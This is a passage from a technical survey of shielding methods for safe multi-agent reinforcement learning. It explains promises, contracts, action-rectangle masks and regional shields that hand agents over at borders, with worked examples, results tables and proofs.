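The promises also made it easier to train the agents. Without shields, a middle car's observations depend on the cars ahead and behind, because the car behind may hit it. Shields prevent that collision, so the observations depend only on the cars ahead. Brorholt and colleagues could therefore train the agents one at a time from front to back, each behind cars whose policies were already fixed. This is the reverse of the order in which the cars secure their promises.

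They measured performance by adding up all the gaps over 100 seconds, so a lower total meant closer following. Training the ten-car platoon in this order brought the total down to 26,435, an average gap of about 29 metres, compared with 71,871 for random driving. A single shielded policy trained to control all nine cars at once did little better than random. The best policy from MAPPO, a standard method for training several agents together, reached 16,854 without a shield, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing. The shielded cars had no safety violations in the tests.

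A central shield can coordinate the cars' actions, so it might sometimes let them drive closer together than the local shields do. Brorholt and colleagues could not measure this difference for ten cars because they could not compute a central shield of that size.

### What the designer must supply

Theorem 2 takes a list of promises and an order as given, so the designer must choose both and check that the promises together imply the global specification. In the platoon, the promises are the parts of the global specification, but in other systems they often have to include more.

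Brorholt and colleagues' second example is a chemical plant with ten production units, each with its own storage. No unit may reach 50 litres, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty. The flow through each pipe varies between 2.15 and 3.15 litres a second. Unit 9 cannot avoid running empty on its own, because the consumer can draw up to 6.3 litres a second through two pipes while the unit's single external supplier may deliver only 2.15.

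Unit 9 therefore needs material from other units, which must not run empty either. The global specification does not include this requirement, so the designers added it to every unit's promise. Units 1 to 3 get material from external suppliers and rely on no other unit. Units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and the later units rely on the earlier ones. Two types of shield were enough, one for units with a single outgoing pipe and one for units with two. Computing them took less than a second.

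Each added promise helps the agents that rely on it but restricts the agent that makes it. If a promise is too strong, the agent that makes it has no shield, and if it is too weak, an agent later in the order may have none. The procedure detects either failure but does not provide a method for changing the promises.

Brorholt and colleagues leave the automatic search for promises to future work. They note that the search is easier in ordinary verification, where the components already exist and a program can test candidate promises against them. In shielding, the promises determine what the components may do, so neither is fixed in advance. They suggest trial and error, for example with a genetic algorithm, which would repeatedly modify and recombine the best sets of promises.

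## Two agents that must not act together: dependence in both directions

In the platoon, the last car could meet its guarantee without help from the others, so the designer could start with that car. When the safety of each agent's action depends on what the other does at the same step, there may be no agent to start with.

Suppose each of two agents chooses 0 (wait) or 1 (act) at every step, and the only unsafe joint action is (1, 1). A central shield would permit (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

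### Two largest rectangles

Separate masks always permit an action rectangle, and these three joint actions do not form one. The masks can instead permit {0} × {0, 1}, where agent 1 always waits and agent 2 is free, or {0, 1} × {0}, where agent 1 is free and agent 2 always waits. Each rectangle contains two joint actions and cannot be enlarged, because letting the waiting agent act would give {0, 1} × {0, 1}, which contains (1, 1).

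There is therefore no single largest safe rectangle. A single controller does not have this problem, because the union of all its winning shields is also a winning shield. But the union of two rectangles is usually not a rectangle, so with separate masks someone has to choose which rectangle to use.

Both agents' masks must also come from the same safe rectangle. Suppose two suppliers compute masks from the same correct model, but agent 1's supplier uses the rectangle in which agent 1 is free, and agent 2's supplier uses the one in which agent 2 is free. Each mask belongs to a safe pair, but the two masks come from different pairs. Both masks are {0, 1}, so the agents can act together.

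If each supplier instead uses the rectangle that restricts its own agent, both masks are {0}. These are the robust masks, since waiting is safe whatever the other agent does and acting is not. Together they permit only (0, 0). Adalat and colleagues use this example to show that robust masks can rule out the best safe behaviour, which happens here if (1, 0) gives the team its highest reward.

### Local views that hide the conflict

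Agents that see only part of the state can reach the same accident even when both follow the same rule. This happened in the earlier example from Brorholt and colleagues, where each agent sees and sets only its own bit. Each agent's view shows that its own bit may be 1, but not that the other bit must then be 0.

The restricted projection removes the value 1 from both views. Each agent must then keep its bit at 0, so this repair gives the robust masks again. If agent 1 instead makes the stronger promise to keep its bit at 0, that promise alone implies the global specification, and agent 2 needs no restriction. The masks {0} and {0, 1} then permit two joint actions instead of one.

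### When exactly one agent must act

Suppose the rule instead requires exactly one agent to act at every step, so the safe joint actions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The step is unsafe if both agents wait or both act, so agent 1 has no action that is safe whatever agent 2 does. Agent 1's robust mask is therefore empty, and by symmetry so is agent 2's.

The agents can still follow the rule forever, for example if agent 1 always acts and agent 2 always waits. As with the two rooms at k = 2, the empty masks show only that neither agent can guarantee safety alone. The safe rectangles are {1} × {0} and {0} × {1}, and each allows each agent only one action. Combining agent 1's mask from one rectangle with agent 2's mask from the other gives (1, 1) or (0, 0), both unsafe.

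With more agents, separate masks can exclude many more safe joint actions. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) mentions a rule that an even number of agents must pick a given action. Ten agents with two choices each have 512 safe joint actions under this rule. If one agent switches and the others do not, the even number becomes odd, so a safe rectangle can give each agent only one choice. Separate masks can therefore permit only one of the 512 safe joint actions at each step.

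### Growing masks from one safe joint action

Melcer and colleagues start from a central shield and turn it into separate masks for agents that cannot communicate. In each state, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick any joint action that the central shield permits. Each agent's mask now contains one action.
2. Take the remaining individual actions one at a time. List the new joint actions that the candidate would make possible, given what the other masks currently permit.
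3. Add the candidate to the agent's mask only if the central shield permits every joint action on this list.

Suppose only (1, 1) is unsafe and the algorithm starts from (0, 0). If it considers agent 1 first, it adds action 1 for that agent, because the only new pair this allows, (1, 0), is safe. It then rejects action 1 for agent 2, because adding it would allow (1, 1). The result is {0, 1} × {0}. If the algorithm considers agent 2 first, the result is {0} × {0, 1}.

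The order gives one agent priority, and the other must accommodate whatever that agent may do. The agents don't need to negotiate while the system runs, because the algorithm has already determined which one must yield.

The algorithm also rejects a candidate if it would leave some agent unable to determine the shield's next state. A central shield may move to different internal states after different joint actions, so an agent that cannot see the others' actions may lose track of the shield's state. For example, an agent that observes only the water flow cannot distinguish a closed valve from an open valve with no water flowing through it.

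If the central shield's permitted sets are already rectangles and every agent can always tell the shield's next state, no other set of separate masks permits strictly more. Otherwise, the algorithm guarantees only that at least one joint action remains.

The loss was small in their tests. Two agents moved on a grid without colliding, and each could move in four directions or stay put, which gives 25 joint actions. The central shield permitted 23.30 of these on average, and the separate masks permitted 22.07. In a harder task in which the agents had momentum, the average fell from 21.67 to 20.81. These averages include many states in which the agents are far apart and need no coordination. When the agents are near each other, the masks let at most one of them enter a contested area.

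The masks prevented every safety violation. In the momentum task with random starting positions, unshielded agents that saw only positions averaged 115.7 violations per 100 test episodes. Agents with separate masks also earned more reward than those with a central shield (80.5 versus 70.8), even though the central shield is more permissive.

*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) suggests why separate masks can do so well. With a central shield, the actions permitted to an agent may depend on facts and actions that the agent cannot see, so its environment appears to keep changing as it learns. A separate mask depends only on what the agent observes.

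The method still requires computing a central shield. The shield for two agents on a grid had 71,130 states, and the one with momentum had 170,348, before duplicate and unreachable states were removed. The guarantee depends on an accurate model. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their model with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had an accurate one. When no model is available, agents can learn masks from experience, as in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but these masks reduce violations without ruling them out.

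### Certifying all the promises at once

Adalat and colleagues start from promises, as in the platoon, but do not put them in an order. Their method checks the whole set together:

1. **Obligations.** The designer gives each agent i an obligation φᵢ, a safety requirement on the run of the system. The tuple ⟨φ₁, …, φₙ⟩ is a contract.
2. **Entailment.** A program checks that every run that satisfies all the obligations also satisfies the global specification.
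3. **Monitors.** The program translates each obligation into a finite automaton that follows the run. The automaton enters a bad state, and stays there, as soon as no continuation can satisfy the obligation.
4. **Product.** A product state x = (s, q₁, …, qₙ) combines the system's state s with the current state of every monitor.
5. **Rectangular winning region.** Starting from all product states, the program repeatedly deletes those in which a monitor is bad or no non-empty action rectangle keeps every successor in the remaining set.
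6. **Masks.** If the starting state survives, the contract is certified. In each surviving state, the program picks one suitable rectangle and gives each agent its side as a mask.

In symbols, if Post(x, a) is the set of possible successors of x under joint action a, each round replaces the current set W by

{ x : no monitor in x is bad, and some rectangle R has Post(x, a) ⊆ W for every a in R }.

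In the example of two heated rooms with k = 2, each room's obligation is to keep its own temperature in range. Neither room can do so alone, so the ordered procedure fails with these obligations, whichever room comes first. The joint check succeeds immediately because both units can stay idle in all 25 safe states.

The masks can permit more than idling. The table shows how many of the 225 combinations of state and joint action they permit when the designer picks a largest rectangle in each state.

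| k | Robust masks | Largest safe rectangles | One shield for both rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| 1 | 81 | 103 | 157 |
| 2 | none exist | 78 | 113 |

To use these masks, each room's controller must read both temperatures, and both controllers must use the same rectangles. Suppose k = 2 and both rooms are at 2 degrees. One largest rectangle lets room 1 cool or idle while room 2 idles or heats. Another lets room 1 idle or heat while room 2 cools or idles. If the controllers use different rectangles, both rooms may cool at once and reach −1, or both may heat and reach 5.

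### Why relying on each other is sound

Adalat and colleagues prove that if a contract is certified and every agent stays within its mask, every run satisfies all the obligations and the global specification.

*Proof.* The run starts in the rectangular winning region. Whenever it is in this region, the agents' joint action belongs to the chosen rectangle, and every successor under every joint action in that rectangle is again in the region. By induction, the run never leaves. No state in the region has a bad monitor, so every obligation holds throughout, and by entailment the global specification holds too. ∎

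The proof avoids the kind of unchecked circular argument that failed for cars 1 and 2, in which agent 1 keeps its obligation because agent 2 does, and vice versa. Such an argument would also fail for the two rooms. Suppose k = 2, T1 = 4 and T2 = 2. If room 1 idles and room 2 heats, T2 rises to 3, so room 2 keeps its obligation, but T1 rises to 6. Room 1 is safe only because room 2's mask accounts for both obligations.

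Once the masks exist, each agent can guarantee on its own that it will stay within its mask. Together, these guarantees imply safety, and none depends on another. Only the computation that finds the masks involves mutual dependence.

Requiring rectangles also leaves the winning region for all the obligations together unchanged. A single joint action is already a rectangle, so the procedure deletes a state only when a monitor is bad there or when even a central controller would have no suitable joint action. Separate masks permit fewer actions than a central shield, but they can keep the system safe from the same starting states if every agent can determine its own mask.

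A contract can therefore pass the check even under the rule that exactly one agent must act. The contract "agent 1 always acts, agent 2 always waits" does so, although both robust masks are empty.

### Choosing among certified contracts

A safe contract with larger masks can be worse for the task. In one of Adalat and colleagues' six test problems, two agents must collect a piece of food too heavy for either alone. If only one tries to load it, the attempt fails and counts as a safety violation, so when both are next to the food, they must either both load or both do something else. Each agent has five other actions, so the largest safe rectangle contains 25 joint actions, none of which collects the food. The safe rectangle that lets them collect it contains only one joint action, in which both load.

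The method therefore builds a library of certified contracts before training, then mostly uses the one with the best recent team reward but sometimes tries others. All the agents switch together, and only between episodes. If one switched earlier than another, their masks could come from different rectangles, as with the two suppliers.

Adalat and colleagues prove that if some certified contract permits an optimal safe policy, the library contains a way to reach the best safe performance, but they do not prove that training will find it.

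The table shows how many contracts were considered for each problem and how many passed. In three of the problems, ordinary separate shields could not enforce the chosen safety rule.

| Problem | Safety rule | Ordinary separate shields | Contracts considered | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | Gaps stay in range | exist | 12,001 | 22 |
| Trains on a single track | No deadlock | exist | 4,097 | 337 |
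| Shared food | No failed attempt to load | exist | 4,097 | 390 |
| Routes on a grid | Reserved routes stay clear | none | 4,097 | 81 |
| Warehouse queue | Empty robots make way for robots with requested shelves | none | 1,369 | 16 |
| Doors and plates | The runner can always get back until it reaches the goal | none | 2 | 1 |

In the last problem, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through them. A robust mask must allow for a holder leaving its plate, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. The certified contract requires the holders to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can cross.

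In the warehouse, none of the certified contracts was stricter than the global rule. Each robot's obligation was its part of that rule, as in the two rooms. Checking the robots together made the difference, because a robot and the one behind it may have to make compatible moves at the same step.

Where ordinary separate shields existed, contract shields earned more reward. Their performance approached that of a shielded learner that controlled all the agents centrally.

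### The price of the product

The number of states in the product is the number in the system multiplied by the number in each monitor. A monitor for a simple rule such as "T1 stays in range" has only one state that is not bad, so it doesn't increase the number of safe states. Obligations with memory need monitors with more states that are not bad. If each of five agents has a monitor with four such states, the product can be up to 1,024 times as large as the system. The program also has to repeat the computation for every candidate contract that passes the entailment check, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of agents.

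The test problems were therefore small. The trains ran on a 7 × 3 grid, and the platoon had three cars with gaps below 20 metres and speeds from 0 to 2. Brorholt and colleagues handled ten cars with gaps up to 200 metres because their ordered promises let them work with two cars at a time. A designer who can find such an order should use it, and keep the joint check for small groups of agents that depend on one another.

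Contracts did not slow down training. One of the learning methods took 0.73 to 1.04 hours per run with contracts, and slightly longer with ordinary separate shields where these existed. These times exclude building the library.

### When agents cannot tell states apart

A mask from the product may depend on the whole state and on every monitor, so a certified contract alone may not be enough to run the agents without communication. Adalat and colleagues therefore also require that each agent be able to work out its own mask from the current contract and its own past observations.

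In an example from the 2024 paper by Melcer and colleagues, two agents each choose a₀ or a₁ in one of two states. They must choose the same action in state s₀ and different actions in state s₁. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart.

Suppose the designer picks rectangles in which agent 1 always chooses a₀. Agent 2 must then choose a₀ in s₀ and a₁ in s₁. Since agent 2 does not know which state it is in, it may take only actions that its masks permit in both, and there are none. If the designer instead has agent 2 always choose a₀, agent 1 can choose a₀ in s₀ and a₁ in s₁. Every rectangle in this example is safe in its own state, but the designer must choose the rectangles together so that agent 2 has an action permitted in both states.

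To find choices that fit, the 2024 method first lists all the largest rectangles in each state. It starts with the rectangle that contains every joint action. When a rectangle contains an unsafe joint action, the method replaces it with smaller ones, each made by removing one agent's part of that joint action. It then discards any rectangle that lies inside another. For the two agents that must not act together, this produces two rectangles, {0} × {0, 1} and {0, 1} × {0}.

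A SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, then picks one rectangle for each state. The formula requires every agent to still have an action available after every possible observation. When agents observe different things, the existence of separate shields is undecidable in general, so no program can always give the right answer. This method always stops, but it sometimes reports failure when a shield exists.

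Remembering earlier observations helps. In one test, two agents on a 6 × 6 grid had to keep moving, could see only adjacent squares, and carried flashlights that briefly let them see further. With a recharge time of six steps and random starting positions, the average reward was −23.8 when the masks used only the current observation, 30.0 when they also used one earlier observation, and 62.9 with two. With a central shield, it was 76.9. Computation time also rose, from less than 0.1 seconds with no earlier observations to 3 seconds with one and 273 seconds with two. The formula for two earlier observations had almost 26 million variables.

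### Three agents on a crowded grid

In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) measured how often limited observation leaves agents without a safe action. Their agents move on a grid, must never occupy the same cell, and cannot communicate. Each sees the cells within a given radius and the rough direction of its target.

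The designer describes the safe behaviour of the whole system, and a program turns this description into a global shield that outputs rectangles. Each agent then tracks which states of the global shield are consistent with its own observations, and may take only actions that its masks permit in all of those states. If no action meets this condition, the shield fails and the composition blocks.

The table compares two shields for three agents on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, which leaves seven free cells. The conservative shield uses a single rectangle that must be safe in every state the system might be in. The permissive shield uses a separate rectangle for each combination of observations the agents might have. The agents picked at random among their permitted actions.

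| Shield | Viewing radius | Runs in which the shield had no action to offer | Runs in which all agents reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 1 | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Permissive | 2 | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| Conservative | 1 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Conservative | 2 | 0% | 0.9% |

Neither shield allowed any collisions, while unshielded agents collided in 96.9% of runs. But collision counts don't show the problems both shields had at radius 1. The permissive shield often left an agent with no safe action, and the conservative shield avoided this mostly by making the agents stay where they were.

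Every position has a safe joint action, because nobody collides if all three agents stay put. The failures behind the 41.4% must therefore come from how the shield chooses its rectangles. For each combination of observations, it picks a rectangle with as many joint actions as possible, which may leave out staying put. For example, if one agent's mask lets it move into a neighbour's cell, the neighbour's mask must forbid staying there. If an agent cannot tell two combinations apart, its masks for them may then have no action in common, as happened to agent 2 with s₀ and s₁.

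These conflicts were rarer with fewer agents or a wider view. With two agents on the same kind of grid, the permissive shield failed in 32.5% of runs at radius 0 but never at radius 1 or 2, where both agents reached their targets in more than 90% of runs.

A fixed schedule can sometimes replace observation. In another example, Yang and Yoshida place two agents with radius 0 on a small grid, where their observations never change, so a shield that uses only the current observation cannot coordinate them. Yang and Yoshida instead specify a sequence of safe positions that takes both agents to their targets, and each local shield follows it by counting steps. A model checker, which examines every possible run, found zero probability of a collision or a shield failure.

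For less predictable tasks, they propose choosing the rectangles with a SAT solver, as in the 2024 method. On the crowded grid, the solver would have at least one solution that never blocks, in which no agent ever moves. Finding one that also lets the agents reach their targets is harder.

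## A map divided into regions: shields that hand over at borders

A designer can also divide a system by place. In a warehouse, one shield could supervise all the robots in the north hall and another all those in the south hall. Each shield checks the actions of the robots in its hall together, so it does not have to limit them to an action rectangle. The difficulty arises at the doorway, where a robot passes from one shield to the other.

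### Requests to leave and join

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, introduced this arrangement for learning agents under the name factored shielding. Each regional shield supervises whichever agents are currently in its region, up to a fixed maximum.

The paper's running example is a row of six cells with a blue agent and an orange agent. Each can move left, move right or stay, and they must not collide. One shield covers cells 1 to 3 and the other covers cells 4 to 6. Every step has three phases:

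1. **Assignment.** A program finds the shield responsible for each agent. If an agent's proposed action would take it across the border, the program replaces the action with two requests: "leave" goes to the shield of the agent's current region, and "join" goes to the shield of the next one.
2. **Shielding.** Each shield checks all the actions and requests it has received together, and replaces unsafe ones with a safe default, here "stay".
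3. **Coordination.** The agent crosses if both shields approve. Otherwise it takes the default action.

Suppose the blue agent stays in cell 3 and the orange agent tries to move left from cell 4. The first shield receives "stay" and "join", which together would put both agents in cell 3, so it blocks the join. The second shield allows the departure, but both shields must allow the move, so the orange agent stays in cell 4.

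The designer computes each regional shield in advance from a safety game in which "join" and "leave" are extra actions. Since any agent may ask to enter at any time, the game must cover every combination of agents up to the maximum.

### The safety argument, case by case

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues prove safety by going through what can happen in a single step.

If no agent asks to cross a border, each shield permits only safe combinations of actions in its own region. This prevents collisions, because two agents can only collide in a cell, and every cell belongs to a region. It would not enforce a rule that agents must keep an empty cell between them, because agents in cells 3 and 4 would break that rule while each was alone in its region.

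If an agent asks to cross and both shields approve, the crossing is safe in both regions.

If the new region's shield blocks the move, the agent stays in its current region. The current region's shield must account for this possibility when it permits the agent to leave. For example, it must not let another agent move into cell 4 just because the orange agent is due to leave. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues include this worst case in the safety game.

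They do not discuss the mirror case, in which the old region's shield refuses and the new region's shield approves. This is harmless for collisions, since the expected agent fails to arrive and a cell stays empty, but it can violate other rules. Suppose a guard post in the new region must always be occupied. The new region's shield might let the guard leave because a replacement has permission to enter. If the old region's shield then holds the replacement back, the post is empty. In general, a regional shield has to account for failed arrivals as well as failed departures.

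### A safe way to wait

The argument also requires a default action that is safe in both regions, whatever the other agents do within their shields. On a grid, staying put works. For moving machines, a safe way to wait can be harder to find.

Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested shields on simulated particles with momentum. They added a "brake" action because "stay" means a particle keeps its current velocity. Faster particles need more distance to stop, so a particle refused entry at a border may be unable to stop in time. Its current region's shield therefore has to slow it down earlier, unless the next region has already accepted it.

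Many aircraft cannot stop in the air. In *Decentralized Control Synthesis for Air Traffic Management in Urban Air Mobility* (2021), Bharadwaj, Carr and colleagues divide the airspace over a city into sectors and compute a separate controller for each. Neighbouring sectors overlap in a handoff area, where an incoming aircraft loiters until the next controller accepts it. Loitering uses energy, so it is a safe default only for a limited time. Each controller therefore has to meet a contract with its neighbours as well as its own sector's rules. Typically, the rules allow at most N aircraft in the sector, and the contract requires that no incoming aircraft wait longer than T steps.

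Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that the whole system meets all the rules if every sector has a controller that meets its own rules and contracts, assuming its neighbours meet theirs. Such controllers may not exist, because a sector with many neighbours may be unable to guarantee quick passage to all of them. The designer also has to choose the limits by hand.

### Waiting at the border

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested factored shields on two navigation tasks with four agents each, more than their central shield could handle. In the antipodal task, unshielded agents collided about 14,419 times over 20,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs, while agents with factored shields never collided. In the cross task, factored shields reduced collisions from about 207 to zero.

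In the antipodal task, unshielded agents earned more reward than shielded agents. On four grid maps with two agents, where a central shield was feasible, agents with factored shields took more steps to reach their targets on every map. On one map, the average rose from 12.0 steps to 14.0. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that switching between shields causes delays.

Xiao and colleagues traced the delays to the shields not sharing information. Suppose one agent wants to move from cell 3 to cell 4, and another wants to follow it from cell 2 to cell 3. A central shield can let both move, because cell 3 becomes free as the second agent arrives. The regional shield for cells 1 to 3 has no information about whether the neighbouring shield will accept the first agent. To keep the handover safe, it delays the second agent in case the first is refused and has to stay in cell 3.

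Their remedy is dynamic shielding, in which the regions move with the agents. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent could reach in the next k steps. When agents come close together, their shields merge into one that checks their actions jointly, and this shield splits again when the agents separate. In tests with four agents on grid maps, both methods prevented all collisions, and agents with dynamic shields needed fewer steps.

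If all the agents gather in one place, the merged shield is a central shield, and computing it could take too long. Xiao and colleagues limit the computation by solving the safety game for only k steps. This weakens the guarantee because, as Brorholt and colleagues point out, safety for the next k steps does not imply safety forever.

For the hot water tank, a shield with a two-second lookahead would allow the valve to open at level 95, since the level could reach only 99 in that time. But the tank may overflow in the third second, while the valve is still locked open. A three-second lookahead gives the correct limit of 93.

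A k-step game carries out only the first rounds of the deletion procedure. It gives the same answer as the full procedure if no later round would delete anything. On a grid where every agent can stay put, one step is enough, because any position without a collision is a winning state. If agents have momentum, k has to be large enough to cover the braking distance. A dynamic shield may also remain in force until its k steps run out, and its last decision then looks only one step ahead, whatever the value of k.

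Xiao and colleagues observed no collisions with up to 12 particles when the shields used a correct model and the particles could brake. In a separate test without braking, where the shields used a learned model, they report only that the safety rate stayed above 90%.

Neither kind of regional shield helps much when agents are crowded together. Brorholt and colleagues note that factored shields save little computation unless few agents ever interact, and dynamic shields similarly lose their advantage if they keep merging.

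### Regions for an agent that cannot see where it is

Regional shields can also help a single agent with poor sensors. Like the agents on the crowded grid, it has to choose actions that are safe in every state it could be in, a set called its belief support. A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible belief supports, so halving the number of states reduces the number of belief supports to about its square root.

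Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) use this fact in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*. In one of their problems, Obstacle(n), an agent crosses an n × n grid with traps. It does not know exactly where it started, and each move may take it one cell or two. It observes only whether its current cell is a trap, the exit or neither. Carr and colleagues divide the grid into quadrants and compute a shield for each.

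The model for a region contains all the region's states, with their real dynamics, and every outside state the agent can reach from them in one step. These outside states are called border states. They are absorbing in the model, which means that once the agent enters one, every action keeps it there. A state in the regional model, including a border state, is unsafe exactly when it is unsafe in the whole system.

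At runtime, each regional shield uses the part of the belief support that lies in its region. The composition is an intersection, so if the agent might be in either the top-left or the top-right quadrant, its action has to satisfy both shields.

The composition theorem requires that the regions together contain every state, and that each regional model's starting states include all of the whole system's possible starting states in that region. Under these conditions, Carr and colleagues prove that no run the composed shield permits reaches an unsafe state. The proof is by induction over the steps. Every possible next state lies in some region or on its border, and an unsafe state there is also unsafe in that region's model, so the region's shield forbids any action that might lead to it.

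The table shows how long the computation took.

| Problem | States in the whole model | States in a regional model | One shield (seconds) | Regional shields (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| Obstacle(8) | 65 | 37 | 18 | 5 |
| Obstacle(10) | 101 | 50 | 598 | 55 |
| Obstacle(16) | 257 | 101 | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle(20) | 401 | 145 | more than 100,000 | 1,605 |

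On the smallest grid, dividing the problem took longer than solving it whole. On the largest, only the regional method finished.

In the learning tests, unshielded agents broke the safety rule 3,153 times on average during training. Agents with a single shield or with regional shields never did. With regional shields, 75% of training runs succeeded, compared with 90% with a single shield. After training, the success rate was 95% for both.

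### A corridor that blocks

The theorem guarantees that no permitted run reaches an unsafe state. It does not guarantee that the composed shield always permits an action, and in a short corridor the shield may permit none.

Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a row of cells. It always knows where it is and can move left, stay or move right. Region A consists of cells 1 to 3, and region B consists of cell 4 and a pit beyond it. Cell 4 slopes so steeply that the agent ends up in the pit whichever action it takes there.

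In A's model, cell 4 is a border state where the agent remains forever. Since it is not a pit, it is safe in A's model, and A's most permissive shield lets the agent move right from cell 3 into cell 4. In B's model, every action in cell 4 leads to the pit, so B's shield permits none of them. The agent may therefore enter cell 4, where the intersection of the two shields allows no action.

Both conditions of the theorem hold, and so does its conclusion that no permitted run reaches the pit. This is because permitted runs that enter cell 4 stop there, but the real agent slides from cell 4 into the pit whatever it does.

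No controller could have prevented the accident in the example with the pump and two tanks, but here the agent could have stayed in cell 3. The composition blocks because B's designer knows that cell 4 is lost and this information does not reach A's shield.

In factored shielding, the join request supplies this information while the system runs. B's shield would refuse to admit an agent to cell 4, and the agent would stay in cell 3. This works only if cell 3 has a safe default. If a conveyor belt in cell 3 carried everything to the right, the refusal would come too late.

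### What the rule on entry states adds

Carr and colleagues consider how an agent enters a region, in the part of their method for agents that must also reach a target. If a region contains none of the system's starting states, they extend the model to include the states from which an agent can enter, and add these to the region's starting states.

In the corridor, B's model now includes cell 3 with its real dynamics. From cell 3, moving right leads to cell 4, which is lost, while staying or moving left is harmless. B's shield for avoiding the pit therefore forbids moving right from cell 3. A's shield still permits that move, but the agent can take only actions that both shields permit, so it never enters cell 4. If the agent also had to reach a target through B, no suitable shield for B would exist, and the designer would find out before the agent moved.

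However, the conditions of the theorem on avoiding unsafe states do not include this extension. They refer only to the starting states of the whole system, so the corridor satisfies them.

The extension also reaches back only one step. Suppose the conveyor belt is in cell 3, so that every action there leads to cell 4. Cell 3 is then lost as well. B's extended model includes cell 3, but nothing in it stops the agent from moving there from cell 2, and A's shield still treats the way through cell 4 as harmless. If the designer computes B's shield anyway, the agent can reach cell 3 and have no permitted action. If the designer requires B's shield to win from all its starting states, the computation finds no shield, although an agent in cell 1 can stay there safely forever. A wider overlap would fix this corridor, but any fixed width would fail if the belt were long enough.

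### Passing losses back across the border

A more general repair is to account for lost border states when computing each region's shield. In the corridor, B's winning region is empty, so the designer marks cell 4 as unsafe in A's model and recomputes A's shield. With the conveyor belt in cell 3, the recomputation rules out cell 3 too, and the shield forbids moving right from cell 2.

One pass in one direction may not be enough, because a loss in A can cause a new loss in B. The full procedure, for a system whose state the controller can observe, is as follows:

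1. Solve the safety game in each region, with every safe border state treated as harmless.
2. In each region's model, mark as unsafe every border state that lies outside the winning region of the neighbour it belongs to.
3. Solve the regional games again with these marks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is no new border state to mark.

Suppose a moving walkway crosses the border between regions A and B three times. Each state's letter gives its region. An agent in A1 can wait or step onto the walkway, which carries it through B1, A2 and B2 and then drops it into a pit in region B. The agent cannot step off. In the table, both regions use the previous round's results.

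| Round | Marked in A's model | Marked in B's model | A's winning region | B's winning region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | A1, A2 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | none | A1 | B1 |
| 3 | B2 | A2 | A1 | empty |
| 4 | B1, B2 | A2 | A1 | empty |

No new marks appear after the fourth round. A's shield then permits only waiting in A1, which is correct. The winning regions reach their final values in round 3, but A's shield from that round still permits stepping onto the walkway. So the designer has to continue until the marks stop changing, even if the regions already have.

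*Border theorem.* Suppose the system has finitely many states, the controller observes the state, and each state belongs to exactly one region. Then the procedure stops, and the union of the final regional winning regions is the global winning region W. The final most permissive regional shields, each used in its own region, together form the most permissive global shield.

*Proof.* The procedure never removes a mark and there are finitely many border states, so it stops. Let V be the union of the final regional winning regions.

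No state of W is ever marked. None is marked at the start. Suppose none is marked at some round. Every state of W has an action whose possible successors all lie in W. In a regional model, each of these successors is either a state of W in the same region or an unmarked border state. The part of W in each region therefore survives the deletion procedure. Only states outside the regional winning regions are marked next, so still no state of W is marked. By induction, W ⊆ V.

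Conversely, take a state s in V. When the procedure stops, s has an action whose possible successors in its own region are winning there and whose other successors are unmarked border states. Each unmarked border state is in its own region's winning region, since otherwise the procedure would have marked it. So all the successors lie in V. Every state in V is therefore safe and has an action that keeps the system in V. W contains every set with this property, so V ⊆ W.

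Hence V = W. The same reasoning shows that a final regional shield permits an action in s exactly when all its successors lie in W, which is the definition of the most permissive global shield. ∎

The composed shield cannot block from any state in W, because the most permissive global shield allows an action in each of them. The proof does not depend on where the borders lie, so a poor division takes more time but gives the same result.

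The number of rounds is at most one more than the number of border states, counted separately in each region's model, because every round after the first marks at least one new state. In practice, the number of rounds depends on how often a loss has to cross a border. Only the marks pass between regions. For example, dividing a 20 × 20 grid with moves of one cell into quadrants puts 76 of the 400 cells next to a border.

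In *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games*, Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2016) use a similar back-and-forth procedure for a system divided by specification instead of by place. They solve a small game for each rule and combine the losing states. They then extend these by one step in the whole system, re-solve any small game that the new losing states affect, and repeat until nothing changes. They prove that this also gives the exact global winning region.

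Tests by Brenguier and colleagues suggest that repeated solving does not always help. The back-and-forth method solved 45 of 68 load-balancing benchmarks, compared with 38 for the standard method. On 108 benchmarks based on a bus arbiter, it solved 93 and the standard method solved 106. They recommend running several methods in parallel.

### When the agent may be on either side

The border theorem assumes that the controller observes the state, so it does not fully repair the method for agents with poor sensors. Suppose an agent cannot tell whether it is in cell 3 (region A) or cell 4 (region B). The only safe action is to move left in cell 3 and right in cell 4. Both cells are winning states when the agent knows its location, so the procedure marks neither. But A's shield permits only left and B's permits only right, so the composition blocks.

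To rule this out, the designer would have to mark sets of possible states, including sets with members on both sides of a border. The number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of states in the regions they span, and dividing the map into regions was meant to avoid that growth.

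## How to check whether given shields can be composed

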